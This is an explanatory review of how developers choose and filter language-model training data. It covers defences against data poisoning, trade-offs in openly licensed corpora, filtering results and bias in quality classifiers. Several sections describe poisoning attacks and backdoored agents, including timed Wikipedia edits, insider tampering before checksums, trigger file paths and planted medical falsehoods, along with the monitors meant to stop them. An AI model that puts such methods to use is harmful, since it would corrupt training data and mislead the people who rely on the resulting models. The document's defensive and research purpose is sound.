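| Fixed copy with a checksum | Changes made after vetting | Poison already in the copy |
| Digital signature, which proves who released a file | Forged releases | A dishonest or hacked publisher |
| Delayed snapshot | Bad edits that moderators undo during the delay | Bad edits that nobody notices |
| Log of sources and changes | Which source supplied a bad document, and what else it supplied | Poison that nobody has discovered |

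Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the datasets' maintainers, and six of the datasets now come with checksums. The team also added an option to verify checksums to the tool used for about three-quarters of the downloads they observed. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no checksums.

Checksums can rule out a lot of usable data when that data stays on other people's websites. One collection began in 2018 with 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Website owners resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons, which changes the checksum just as an attack would, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million available images. Text takes up much less space, and a developer can avoid the problem by storing a copy when vetting it, if the licence allows.

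Delays are better suited to sources that anyone can edit. Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikimedia hold back each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The share missed would fall fivefold, from 50% to 10%, which would cut the 240 exposures in the exposure model to 48.

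Wikimedia could also copy the articles in random order, so that attackers wouldn't know when to edit them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles, as long as attackers didn't keep restoring their edits from new accounts. Both methods would work less well for little-read articles and for languages with few moderators, and neither would stop an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

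Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged before the paper came out that Wikipedia's snapshots were vulnerable to well-timed edits. Two years later, official guidance from the United States and its allies still described them as vulnerable.

### What official guidance recommends

That guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organizations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it also applies to developers.

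The agencies recommend using only authoritative sources "to the extent possible". They also advise organizations to:

- record where data came from and every later change, in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions;
- verify files with checksums when storing or moving them;
- have each person who revises a dataset sign the new version;
- use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

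An organization that can't afford to check web-crawled data should avoid it, the agencies add, until better ways of establishing trust exist.

This supports vetting, but the agencies are less confident about how to choose the sources. For web crawls, they call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They prefer a consensus approach, in which a developer accepts an item only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites at once.

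The agencies' example is a picture with its caption, and the approach would be harder to apply to prose. Much original writing appears in only one place, so a consensus rule would throw it out. Agreement between sites can also be misleading, for example when many of them have copied the same state-written text.

Some of the agencies' other advice also has weaknesses. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison when there are few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference in those cases. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly certify a dataset with a backdoor that nobody had found.

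### Checking what the model does

Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what enters the corpus, but they consider it more practical to monitor the finished agent, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger looks like, a backdoored agent has to run a command before it can do harm, and a safeguard can block that command. Developers can run agents in a sealed-off part of the computer, limit their permissions, allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a classifier screen each action.

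This approach has a clear advantage when the trigger is ordinary text, such as the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A developer can't remove these paths from requests without making the agent less useful, but can still stop the agent from running a script from an unknown server.

Monitoring a model's actions works less well when the harm lies in what it writes. A model that has learned to favour one aircraft maker or to exaggerate the risks of a vaccine can mislead people without running any command. For medicine, Alber and colleagues built a check that compares the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content and that 81.3% of its warnings were correct. Few subjects have such a well-organized body of facts, and it is hard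 to imagine a similar database for political opinions or product recommendations.

Developers can use both defences. If vetting kept out nine attacks in ten and a check on actions stopped nine in ten of the rest, one attack in a hundred would succeed. This assumes that the defences fail independently, which may be too optimistic. An attacker could disguise a malicious command as a routine software installation, which might get past both the person vetting the source and the program monitoring the agent.

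Although Hu and colleagues prefer monitoring to cleaning the data, they argue that developers should treat the provenance of the corpus as part of an agent's security, alongside its later training and deployment. Their preference rests more on the difficulty of cleaning the data than on measured success with monitoring, since they did not test how well any of the monitoring methods would stop their backdoor.

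### Insiders, suppliers and honest mistakes

Vetting sources does little against people who already have access to the data. In proposing their defences, Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who compiles, publishes or downloads a dataset is honest. A dishonest employee could add poisoned documents before the publisher computes the checksum, and every customer's copy would then pass the check. The NSA guidance recommends that organizations protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives. Signed revisions can help investigators identify who made a change, but only after someone notices a problem.

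A trustworthy supplier can also be hacked, or pass on a problem from its own suppliers. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public record of each dataset's contents, so that an attacker who broke into a publisher's systems couldn't secretly send one customer a different version. A developer who trains on text written by another model, as NVIDIA does, also depends on the sources behind that model. The NSA guidance warns that compromised data used to train one model can affect later models built on it.

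Finally, a trusted source can be wrong in good faith. TechSpot notes that PubMed still contains papers on treatments that doctors have since replaced with better ones. Such a paper has a known author, a reputable publisher and an unaltered text, so it passes provenance checks. Its publication date may help a developer give more weight to newer research, but someone still has to compare its claims with current evidence.

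## What abilities does a model gain and lose?

A developer who trains only on vetted sources gives up most of the text on the web. How much ability the model loses depends largely on whether the developer runs short of computing power or of text. A developer with only enough computing power to train on a small part of the available text benefits from choosing the best part, but one who can train on the good text many times over may gain more from adding worse text than from repeating the good text again.

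### When computing power is the limit

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much careful selection helps in *DataComp-LM*. They gathered 240 trillion tokens from all the Common Crawl releases before 2023 and ran 416 experiments with different training sets and amounts of computation. Their best selection kept 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but training it took 6.6 times as much computation. Newer models of this size score much higher, but the saving in computation explains why developers filter their data.

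A training run of 2.6 trillion tokens uses about a ninetieth of that pool. The developer has to leave out nearly everything anyway, so each page of spam included takes the place of a better one.

The choice of filtering classifier greatly affected MMLU scores, which ranged from 35% to 44% for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens. The best classifier was a simple one that uses pairs of neighbouring words. Human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text, which weakens the case that careful readers can pick sources that make a model more capable.

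Li, Fang and colleagues also compared four existing corpora. RefinedWeb, which consists entirely of filtered Common Crawl pages, did better than two corpora that add curated sources such as Wikipedia. Those two relied on Common Crawl's cruder text extraction, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison shows that a developer can build a good training set without curated sources, but it doesn't show that such sources are useless.

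### What models learn from openly licensed text

The best evidence on the opposite approach, training without a general crawl, comes from work on copyright. In June 2025, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released *The Common Pile v0.1*, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources that are openly licensed or in the public domain, including research papers, court decisions, patents, program code, Wikipedia and old books. The team admitted a source only if they were confident that the real copyright holder had granted the licence. They took some pages from Common Crawl, but checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those that put all their content under an open licence.

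Filtering and removing duplicates cut the collection to 1.8 terabytes. The team used only a quarter of the patents and repeated most of the sources they considered high quality six times. By their figures, this turned about 315 billion distinct tokens into a mixture of 1 trillion. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on this mixture and another on two passes through it.

About 30% of the Common Pile's training mixture comes from wikis, the question site Stack Exchange, discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub and a public chat network, all of which accept text from strangers. Comma therefore shows what a model loses when a developer requires open licences, but not the effect of also excluding sources that attackers could write to. Excluding those sources would shrink the corpus further.

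Kandpal and colleagues compared each Comma model with others of about the same size and training length. The scores are percentages.

| Test | What it asks for | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Five rivals | Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.8 | 42.8–50.8 | 45.8 | 45.2–49.5 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 68.4 | 65.4–70.5 | 71.8 | 67.5–69.5 |
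| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 42.4 | 27.8–45.2 | 49.8 | 28.2–48.5 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 75.7 | 68.6–75.4 | 78.6 | 71.7–80.2 |
| HellaSwag | The likely next step in an everyday scene | 62.6 | 70.3–77.6 | 64.4 | 73.4–76.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Simple science plus common knowledge | 47.0 | 48.2–51.2 | 46.2 | 48.0–52.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 59.4 | 57.2–63.3 | 64.0 | 61.8–66.6 |
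| PIQA | How to do practical things | 70.8 | 76.0–78.0 | 72.5 | 76.7–77.9 |
| SocialIQA | How people behave and react | 50.8 | 46.9–50.3 | 52.3 | 48.5–51.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programs, ten tries | 36.5 | 11.1–27.6 | 44.2 | 18.2–43.1 |
| MBPP | Short programs, ten tries | 35.5 | 15.9–33.9 | 41.5 | 27.5–43.8 |
| Average | | 54.7 | 48.6–54.5 | 57.4 | 51.6–58.8 |

On average, the two Comma models, which were trained on licensed text, performed about as well as the models they were compared with. They were strong at programming and academic subjects, but both scored below every comparison model on HellaSwag, PIQA and OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, the Comma model with less training was 7.7 points behind the weakest comparison model, and training for twice as long didn't close that gap.

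The rivals date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers made many other choices differently. To isolate the effect of the text, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Five of them show the pattern:

| Corpus | Main contents | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Almost only government documents | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
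| Common Corpus | Openly licensed text in many languages | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| Comma mixture | The filtered Common Pile | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| OSCAR | Lightly filtered web text | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| FineWeb | Carefully filtered web text | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |

The Comma mixture matched FineWeb on science and academic knowledge but fell about 8 points behind on both everyday tests. Since every model trained on the same number of tokens, the gap must come from the kind of text. Kandpal and colleagues point to earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. Few people think to put an open licence on a blog post, whereas a university may require its researchers to publish under one.

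Stricter licence rules can narrow a corpus further. KL3M, the weakest corpus on all four tests, excludes text with a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to release the result on the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a mainly Dutch collection that also excludes such text, because a model trained on it might have to carry the same licence. This rule excludes Wikipedia, which has a share-alike licence and is the source that developers most often treat as an example of good text.

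*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a later model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained only on the Common Pile for about 170 billion tokens. It outscored other models of its size trained on licensed text, but trailed the 7-billion-parameter Comma models and models trained on unlicensed text. Its developers built it for copyright research and did not search for the best mixture of sources. For the last 13.5 billion tokens, they drew 70% of the text from Wikimedia's sites, so the model's openly licensed training data relied heavily on pages that anyone can edit.

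The amount of curated text limits a model more than the quality of that text does. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which Kandpal and colleagues include as a reference point, trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored 77.0% on MMLU, against 49.8% for the better Comma model. A developer would have to repeat the whole filtered Common Pile nearly 80 times to train on that many tokens. The supply is growing, though. About half of the collection, by size, dates from 2020 or later.

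Text runs out sooner in other languages. *The German Commons* has enough text to train a model with just under 8 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who wanted to train a larger model, or train for longer, would have to repeat text.

### When text is the limit

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the case where a developer has plenty of computing power but a fixed supply of text. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool that Li, Fang and colleagues built and made five filtered versions of it.

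| Filter | Pages that pass | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Those without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Those a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Those that also survive the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

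They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, many of them for dozens of passes through the text. They judged each model mainly by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They measured loss on three collections of clean text, one of them educational and one machine-written, so any bias in the test would have favoured the filtered versions.

Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. The five filtered versions gave better results at first but stopped helping sooner, and the larger the model, the earlier the unfiltered sample overtook them. For the smallest model, the unfiltered sample never overtook the versions made with the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes through the full sample.

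The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it may have done worse only because a large model needs more text than that. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of text filtered just as strictly. The full sample and the looser filters still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

Li, Fang and colleagues found that selection methods ranked in much the same order for small and large models, which seems to conflict with these results. But they gave their larger models larger pools to select from, so good text never became scarce. Reflection's engineers saw a milder version of the later result with Beam, when their larger test models did best on a wider selection of pages.

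### How far away is the crossover?

Unfiltered text takes far longer to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered sample overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, the largest unfiltered sample never overtook RefinedWeb.

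Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens. They made one projection by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another by assuming four passes through the text. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate of training cost shows how extreme that is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Four passes through 240 trillion tokens make 960 trillion training tokens, which would be enough to train a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters, compared with Beam's half a trillion.

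Current training runs use far less computation than the crossover estimate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The crossover estimate is 10,000 times higher. Kaplan's figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to a clarification reported by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is a tenth of the crossover estimate.

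The projection also goes far beyond the evidence. The largest sample in the experiments was 10 billion tokens, so the team extended the trend by a factor of 24,000. They compared the full crawl only with RefinedWeb at these larger sizes, and did not test models with later training or newer designs. The estimate is best taken as a sign that developers with today's budgets should keep filtering the general web.

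Developers of curated corpora run out of text much earlier. Kandpal and colleagues already repeated sources six times in a fairly short training run, and Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes. A large developer with only a few hundred billion vetted tokens would therefore probably gain from extra web text at compute budgets far below 10³⁰. Nobody in this work tested that directly, because all five filters select text by its content, not its source.

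### Why junk does less harm than falsehoods

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to their sample: random strings of letters arranged like words, and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds made the smallest model worse. They harmed the 330-million-parameter model much less, and most amounts of shuffled text improved it after about 11 billion tokens of training. "France" and "Paris" still tend to appear together in a shuffled page, and a model can learn from that.

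Other studies that Mohri and colleagues cite found different amounts of harm from junk data. Allen-Zhu and Li found, in an experiment with artificial data, that junk significantly reduced how much knowledge models could store. Ru and colleagues trained models on random numbers and saw only a small drop in performance. Model size may explain some of this difference. There is strong evidence that junk wastes computing power and hurts small models, but weak evidence that it does lasting harm to large models trained long enough to learn from the rest of their data.

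A simple mathematical model shows why size might matter. Suppose the training data comes from several tasks, each with its own pattern, and the inputs for one task never resemble those for another. The model is a matrix of rank *r*, which means it can represent at most *r* independent patterns. If the data contains *ρ* patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest possible error is:

error = σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_ρ + unavoidable noise

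A model with *r* smaller than *ρ* has to drop the weakest patterns, some of which may be useful. Once *r* reaches *ρ*, the sum is zero, and the model can store the junk separately so that it doesn't interfere with anything else. This system is much simpler than a language model, but its behavior matches the experimental results.

The argument holds only if the junk looks different from good text. A well-written page with the wrong capital of France looks just like one with the right capital. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size will learn the wrong answer if it sees enough such pages.

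They use a second model to work out when a filter helps with this problem. Let *p* be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer. Let *t* be the share of this correct text that passes the filter, and *f* the share of the incorrect text that passes. After filtering, the share that is correct becomes:

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/*t*)

Suppose 90% of the text on a subject is correct. A filter that passes half the correct text and a tenth of the incorrect text raises that share to about 98%. If correct and incorrect text pass equally often, the share stays at 90%. If incorrect text passes twice as often, the share falls to 82%.

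The same formula applies to a list of trusted sources. Vetting improves accuracy on a subject if the list excludes a larger proportion of the errors than of the correct text. A list of good journals probably meets this condition on most scientific subjects. Relying on a national archive could reduce accuracy about a war if the archive's main holdings on it are the propaganda ministry's bulletins. The formula covers only accuracy, not what a model loses when it has less text to learn from.

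Mohri and colleagues argue that outright falsehoods are fairly rare in Common Crawl. They searched their crawl data for documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify each document. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. The ratio was similar in biology and medical genetics, and in world religions they found no documents that contradicted the correct answer.

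This was a small check on textbook questions with settled answers. Far more people have a motive to lie about vaccines, elections or their own products than about the genetics of a rare disease. The crawl also predates 2023. An average over the whole web is a poor guide to what an attacker can do by concentrating on one subject, as the New York University team did when it increased harmful medical answers with one planted token in every 100,000. Tolerance for random junk also doesn't protect a model against a backdoor, because the planted documents contain a consistent pattern that a large model can learn.

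### Harmful language

Curated corpora usually contain little abuse or hate speech, and many developers filter out what there is. A freshly pretrained model is then less likely to produce such language, but may also be worse at recognizing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving out this language can even make the finished model harder to correct.

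The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the posts didn't replace any of it.

Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognizing toxic statements. A moderate amount also slightly raised MMLU scores. The internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text separated toxic from harmless statements more cleanly. The difference was only about one percentage point on average, but more of the model's components could distinguish the two very accurately.

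The explanation the team offers starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The team measures the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept *i* as:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the directions of the two concepts, each with length 1. A value of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares a direction with another. In a tiny model with 12 artificial concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement. As the team added examples of it, its entanglement fell to the level of the other concepts.

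This matters for a correction method called activation steering, in which a developer shifts the model's internal activity away from an unwanted concept as it generates text. If toxicity overlaps with harmless concepts, steering away from it damages those too. Li, Chen and colleagues steered their models at three strengths. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. With strong steering, adding 4chan text to the training data reduced toxicity up to a point, then increased it. The steered models also kept more of their general abilities than models corrected by several other methods.

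The experiment supports including some harmful text if the developer corrects the model afterwards. It doesn't show how much such text a leading model needs, since it used small models and short training runs, and the team calls the 25% share exaggerated. It also dealt with offensive language, which readers and classifiers can recognize fairly easily. A model that has seen many planted falsehoods has no similar advantage unless something in its training marks them as false.

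### Daily life, the news and the distant past

The proportions of the Comma mixture show the gaps in the Common Pile. Research papers from a single collection make up 27.4% of the mixture, and Stack Exchange makes up another 13.5%. A site of recipes and food news makes up only 0.012%. News text from 20 outlets with open licences makes up 0.038%, even though the team repeated it six times.

A model trained on this mixture can still learn about recent events from Wikipedia, parliamentary debates and new research, but it will see much less of the news coverage and public reaction from the time. Kandpal and colleagues collected the text in late 2024 and did not test the models' knowledge of the news, so the size of this gap is unknown. Any corpus goes out of date, but developers can replace a general crawl with a newer one, whereas updates to a vetted corpus depend on how quickly its sources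 publish.

Some omissions are deliberate. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) describe another mostly openly licensed corpus. They removed English Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people from it to keep models from memorizing facts about people, who might object if a model got those facts wrong. Removing these articles also leaves a model less able to answer simple questions about a living scientist or last year's cup final.

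Old text is plentiful because copyright expires. In the United States, books published before 1929 were in the public domain when Kandpal and colleagues made their collection. Most later books are still under copyright, and open licences are common mainly in academic publishing. A licensed collection can therefore contain many novels from 1910 and many scholarly books from 2020, but very few popular books from the decades between.

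A model might pick up dated attitudes from this material. For example, a household manual from 1910 may assume that a wife obeys her husband, and a medical book from the same period may recommend treatments that doctors now consider dangerous. Such books would still meet most criteria for a trusted source.

The risk depends on how much old text a developer uses. Three collections of mostly old books make up about 5.5% of the filtered Common Pile, but the team reduced them to 1.9% of Comma's main training mixture and left them out of the final phase. The mixture also contains centuries of US court decisions (1.9%) and British parliamentary debates going back to 1918 (1.4%).

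In one variant, Kandpal and colleagues raised the share of pre-1929 books to 18.7% of the text in the first third of training, and most of the rest was patents. After two further stages with better text, the model's average score was 53.5%, almost the same as the 53.6% of the comparable main run. Using more old books early in training therefore seems to have done little harm to its scores. But the tests cover science, common sense and programming, so they would not show whether the model had absorbed the social views of 1910. Giving old text less weight is a simple way to reduce that risk, though it is still unknown how much old text it takes to change a model's attitudes.

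### Machine-written text

Mohri and colleagues say little about machine-written pages. Their crawl ends before 2023 and probably contains few of them, and they call the effect of a larger share unclear. Their results on random strings don't show what that effect would be, because a chatbot's article is fluent and so harder than nonsense for a model to distinguish from other text. The article may be useful if it is correct, but an invented fact in it may do the same harm as a human author's mistake.

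Machine-written text can help when developers control how it is made. Nguyen and colleagues added large amounts of it, mainly exercises in mathematics, programming and reasoning, to their licensed corpus. They generated the exercises using only permissively licensed models, starting from permissively licensed or public-domain material. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from this corpus and from several others.

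On average, their corpus outperformed the other licensed ones and came close to Li, Fang and colleagues' selection from the web, but NVIDIA's best web corpus did better. Their corpus was especially strong in mathematics and programming. On HellaSwag, PIQA and two similar tests, it did no better than the Comma mixture, and both trailed the web corpora. The exercises improved the skills they were written to teach but didn't make up for the missing everyday text.

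Some of the gain may also come from practice on questions similar to those in the tests. The corpus includes the official training questions for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the team used other GSM8K questions to measure mathematical ability. The corpus also includes many multiple-choice exercises, which may help a small model with the format of MMLU. The team checked for overlap with the test questions themselves, but practice on similar questions can still help a model.

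These results show that text isn't harmful to a model just because another model wrote it. But the exercises came from known models, so the results don't show how much anonymous machine-written text a developer can safely take from the open web.

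## Whose writing is left out?

When a developer leaves out the blogs and hobby pages missing from licensed corpora, the training data contains fewer examples of how their writers use language and describe their own lives. Most research on whose writing gets left out is about content filters on the open web rather than lists of approved sources. It is still relevant to those lists, because a common kind of quality filter selects web pages that resemble a short list of trusted texts.

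### How a quality classifier learns what is good

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual steps:

1. The developer picks a small set of reference texts that people already regard as good, such as Wikipedia articles or books.
2. The developer takes an equal number of random pages from a web crawl.
3. Software turns every text into a list of numbers. These may be counts of words and short phrases, or the output of a small language model that gives similar texts similar numbers.
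4. A classifier learns to tell the reference texts from the random pages.
5. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong to the reference set.
6. The developer keeps the pages that score above a line, for example the top 10%.

A perfect classifier would give a page *x* this score:

score(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) ÷ (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

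Here *p*_ref(*x*) is how common such a page is among the reference texts, and *p*_web(*x*) is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose film reviews make up 2% of the reference texts and 0.5% of the crawl. A classifier that could recognize only the type of page would score them 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. If posts in a regional dialect make up 0.01% of the reference texts and 0.09% of the crawl, the same classifier would score them 0.1, however accurate or well written they are.

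In this process, people judge quality only when they choose the reference texts. The classifier then measures how closely other texts resemble them, though developers usually call the result a quality score. Some newer classifiers are instead trained to reproduce a language model's grades for educational value, but style affects their scores too. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that the same content scored higher on average when written in the style of an encyclopedia, in all 26 subject areas tested.

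Developers often apply several filters in a row, which compounds any difference in pass rates. Suppose 10% of a pool of a million pages are in a dialect, and each filter passes 5% of the dialect pages it receives and 20% of the others. After two filters, 250 dialect pages and 36,000 others remain, so the dialect's share has fallen from 10% to about 0.7%.

| Stage | Dialect pages | Other pages | Dialect share |
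|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| After one filter | 5,000 | 180,000 | 2.7% |
| After two filters | 250 | 36,000 | 0.7% |

There was one dialect page for every 9 others at the start. Other pages passed each filter four times as often, so there was one for every 36 after the first filter and one for every 144 after the second. As with filtering for accuracy, the result depends on how the two pass rates compare, not on how strict the filter is.

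Real filters probably compound less than this. The dialect pages that pass the first filter are the ones most like the reference texts, so a similar second filter would pass more than 5% of them. But the calculation should also include a list of approved sources, which can remove more dialect pages than any classifier. If speakers of the dialect write mainly on forums and the list contains no forums, almost none of their pages get through.

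### School newspapers

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of whose text these filters prefer. The team used OpenAI's published description to rebuild the filter applied to training data for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Their reference texts were 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, the Books3 collection and an open copy of WebText, and their random pages were 240 million words from Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter told the two apart correctly about 92% of the time.

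They then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Student journalists write about much the same things everywhere, and the school's address links each paper to census data. Schools scored higher if they were larger, or if they were in wealthier, more urban or better-educated areas. A rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score went with any one of these:

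- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of local adults having a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is small, but they add up. The team estimates that a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than a same-sized school in a wholly rural county where 20% have degrees and homes are worth a quarter as much.

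All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools, while topic, length and choice of pronouns explained about 34% of the variation between opinion pieces. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The main comparison of schools didn't adjust for topic, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students wrote about.

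The sample is also limited to schools that used one company's website template and kept their archives online. The census figures describe neighbourhoods, so they don't show whether a particular student was rich or poor.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, so developers can't rely on a filter like this to keep out misinformation. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Poetry and plays that won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction.

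### Occupations and regions

High school students are a narrow group of writers. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They extracted each site's topic and, where possible, the owner's occupation and country. They also ran another page from each site through ten filters from published models, six that judged quality and four that detected whether a page was in English.

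For most of the filters, the team calculated the effect of removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote the pages, every group would lose about 10%. The copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. If a developer kept only the top tenth instead, 38% of the pages by news correspondents would remain. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower, but the relationship was weak.

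Lucy and colleagues had predicted that filters would score pages by organizations, which can pay for editors, higher than pages by individuals, but found the opposite. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. However, one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, though the study included only pages that another detector had already rated as probably English. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed languages or repeated their text in translation. Others were in English but full of local names, which lowered their scores.

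Topic generally had a stronger effect on the quality classifiers than region or whether the owner was an individual. This is consistent with the finding on school newspapers. A filter trained on news and encyclopedias seems to favour mainly the subjects they cover, and to favour some groups of people largely because they write about those subjects.

### African American English

Dialect is a more direct test, because two people can write about the same thing in different varieties of a language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 public corpora for African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the corpora meant for general use.

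By their counts, a word list meant to remove obscene pages cut C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, by about 8%, but it removed 37% of the documents the classifier had labelled as African American English. Documents with that label make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passes an educational classifier. The share falls to about a thirtieth, compared with a quarter in the example above.

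The labels are unreliable, however. When native speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the labelled texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. A good educational filter should remove such lists, so part of the thirtyfold drop is probably harmless.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on web pages in African American English and in the mainstream variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising, since Wikipedia contains very little of the dialect. Filtering for resemblance to a trusted source therefore doesn't always put a dialect at a disadvantage, so developers have to test each filter.

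Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation in African American English than tweets and song lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of a corpus more than the filters do. If so, curators need to find transcripts themselves, because removing the filters won't add any.

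More text isn't always better, either. The native speakers judged that about half of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these appeared to be machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising, so a model trained on them could learn a caricature of it.

### Filters meant to reduce harm

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted the people mentioned on web pages, not the people who wrote them. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five Common Crawl samples and applied seven filters: two lists of offensive words, three classifiers for toxic language, and two quality classifiers.

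The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. One list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, partly because it targets pornography. The quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often, and the stricter one removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women.

The quality classifiers have a larger effect than the word list because they removed much more text. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions in the samples. By Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, the word list would lower that share to about 21.2%, and the stricter quality classifier would raise it to about 24.7%. The list's bias hardly changes the balance of the corpus. The samples cover only people in the database Wikidata, so they may not show what happens to text about other people.

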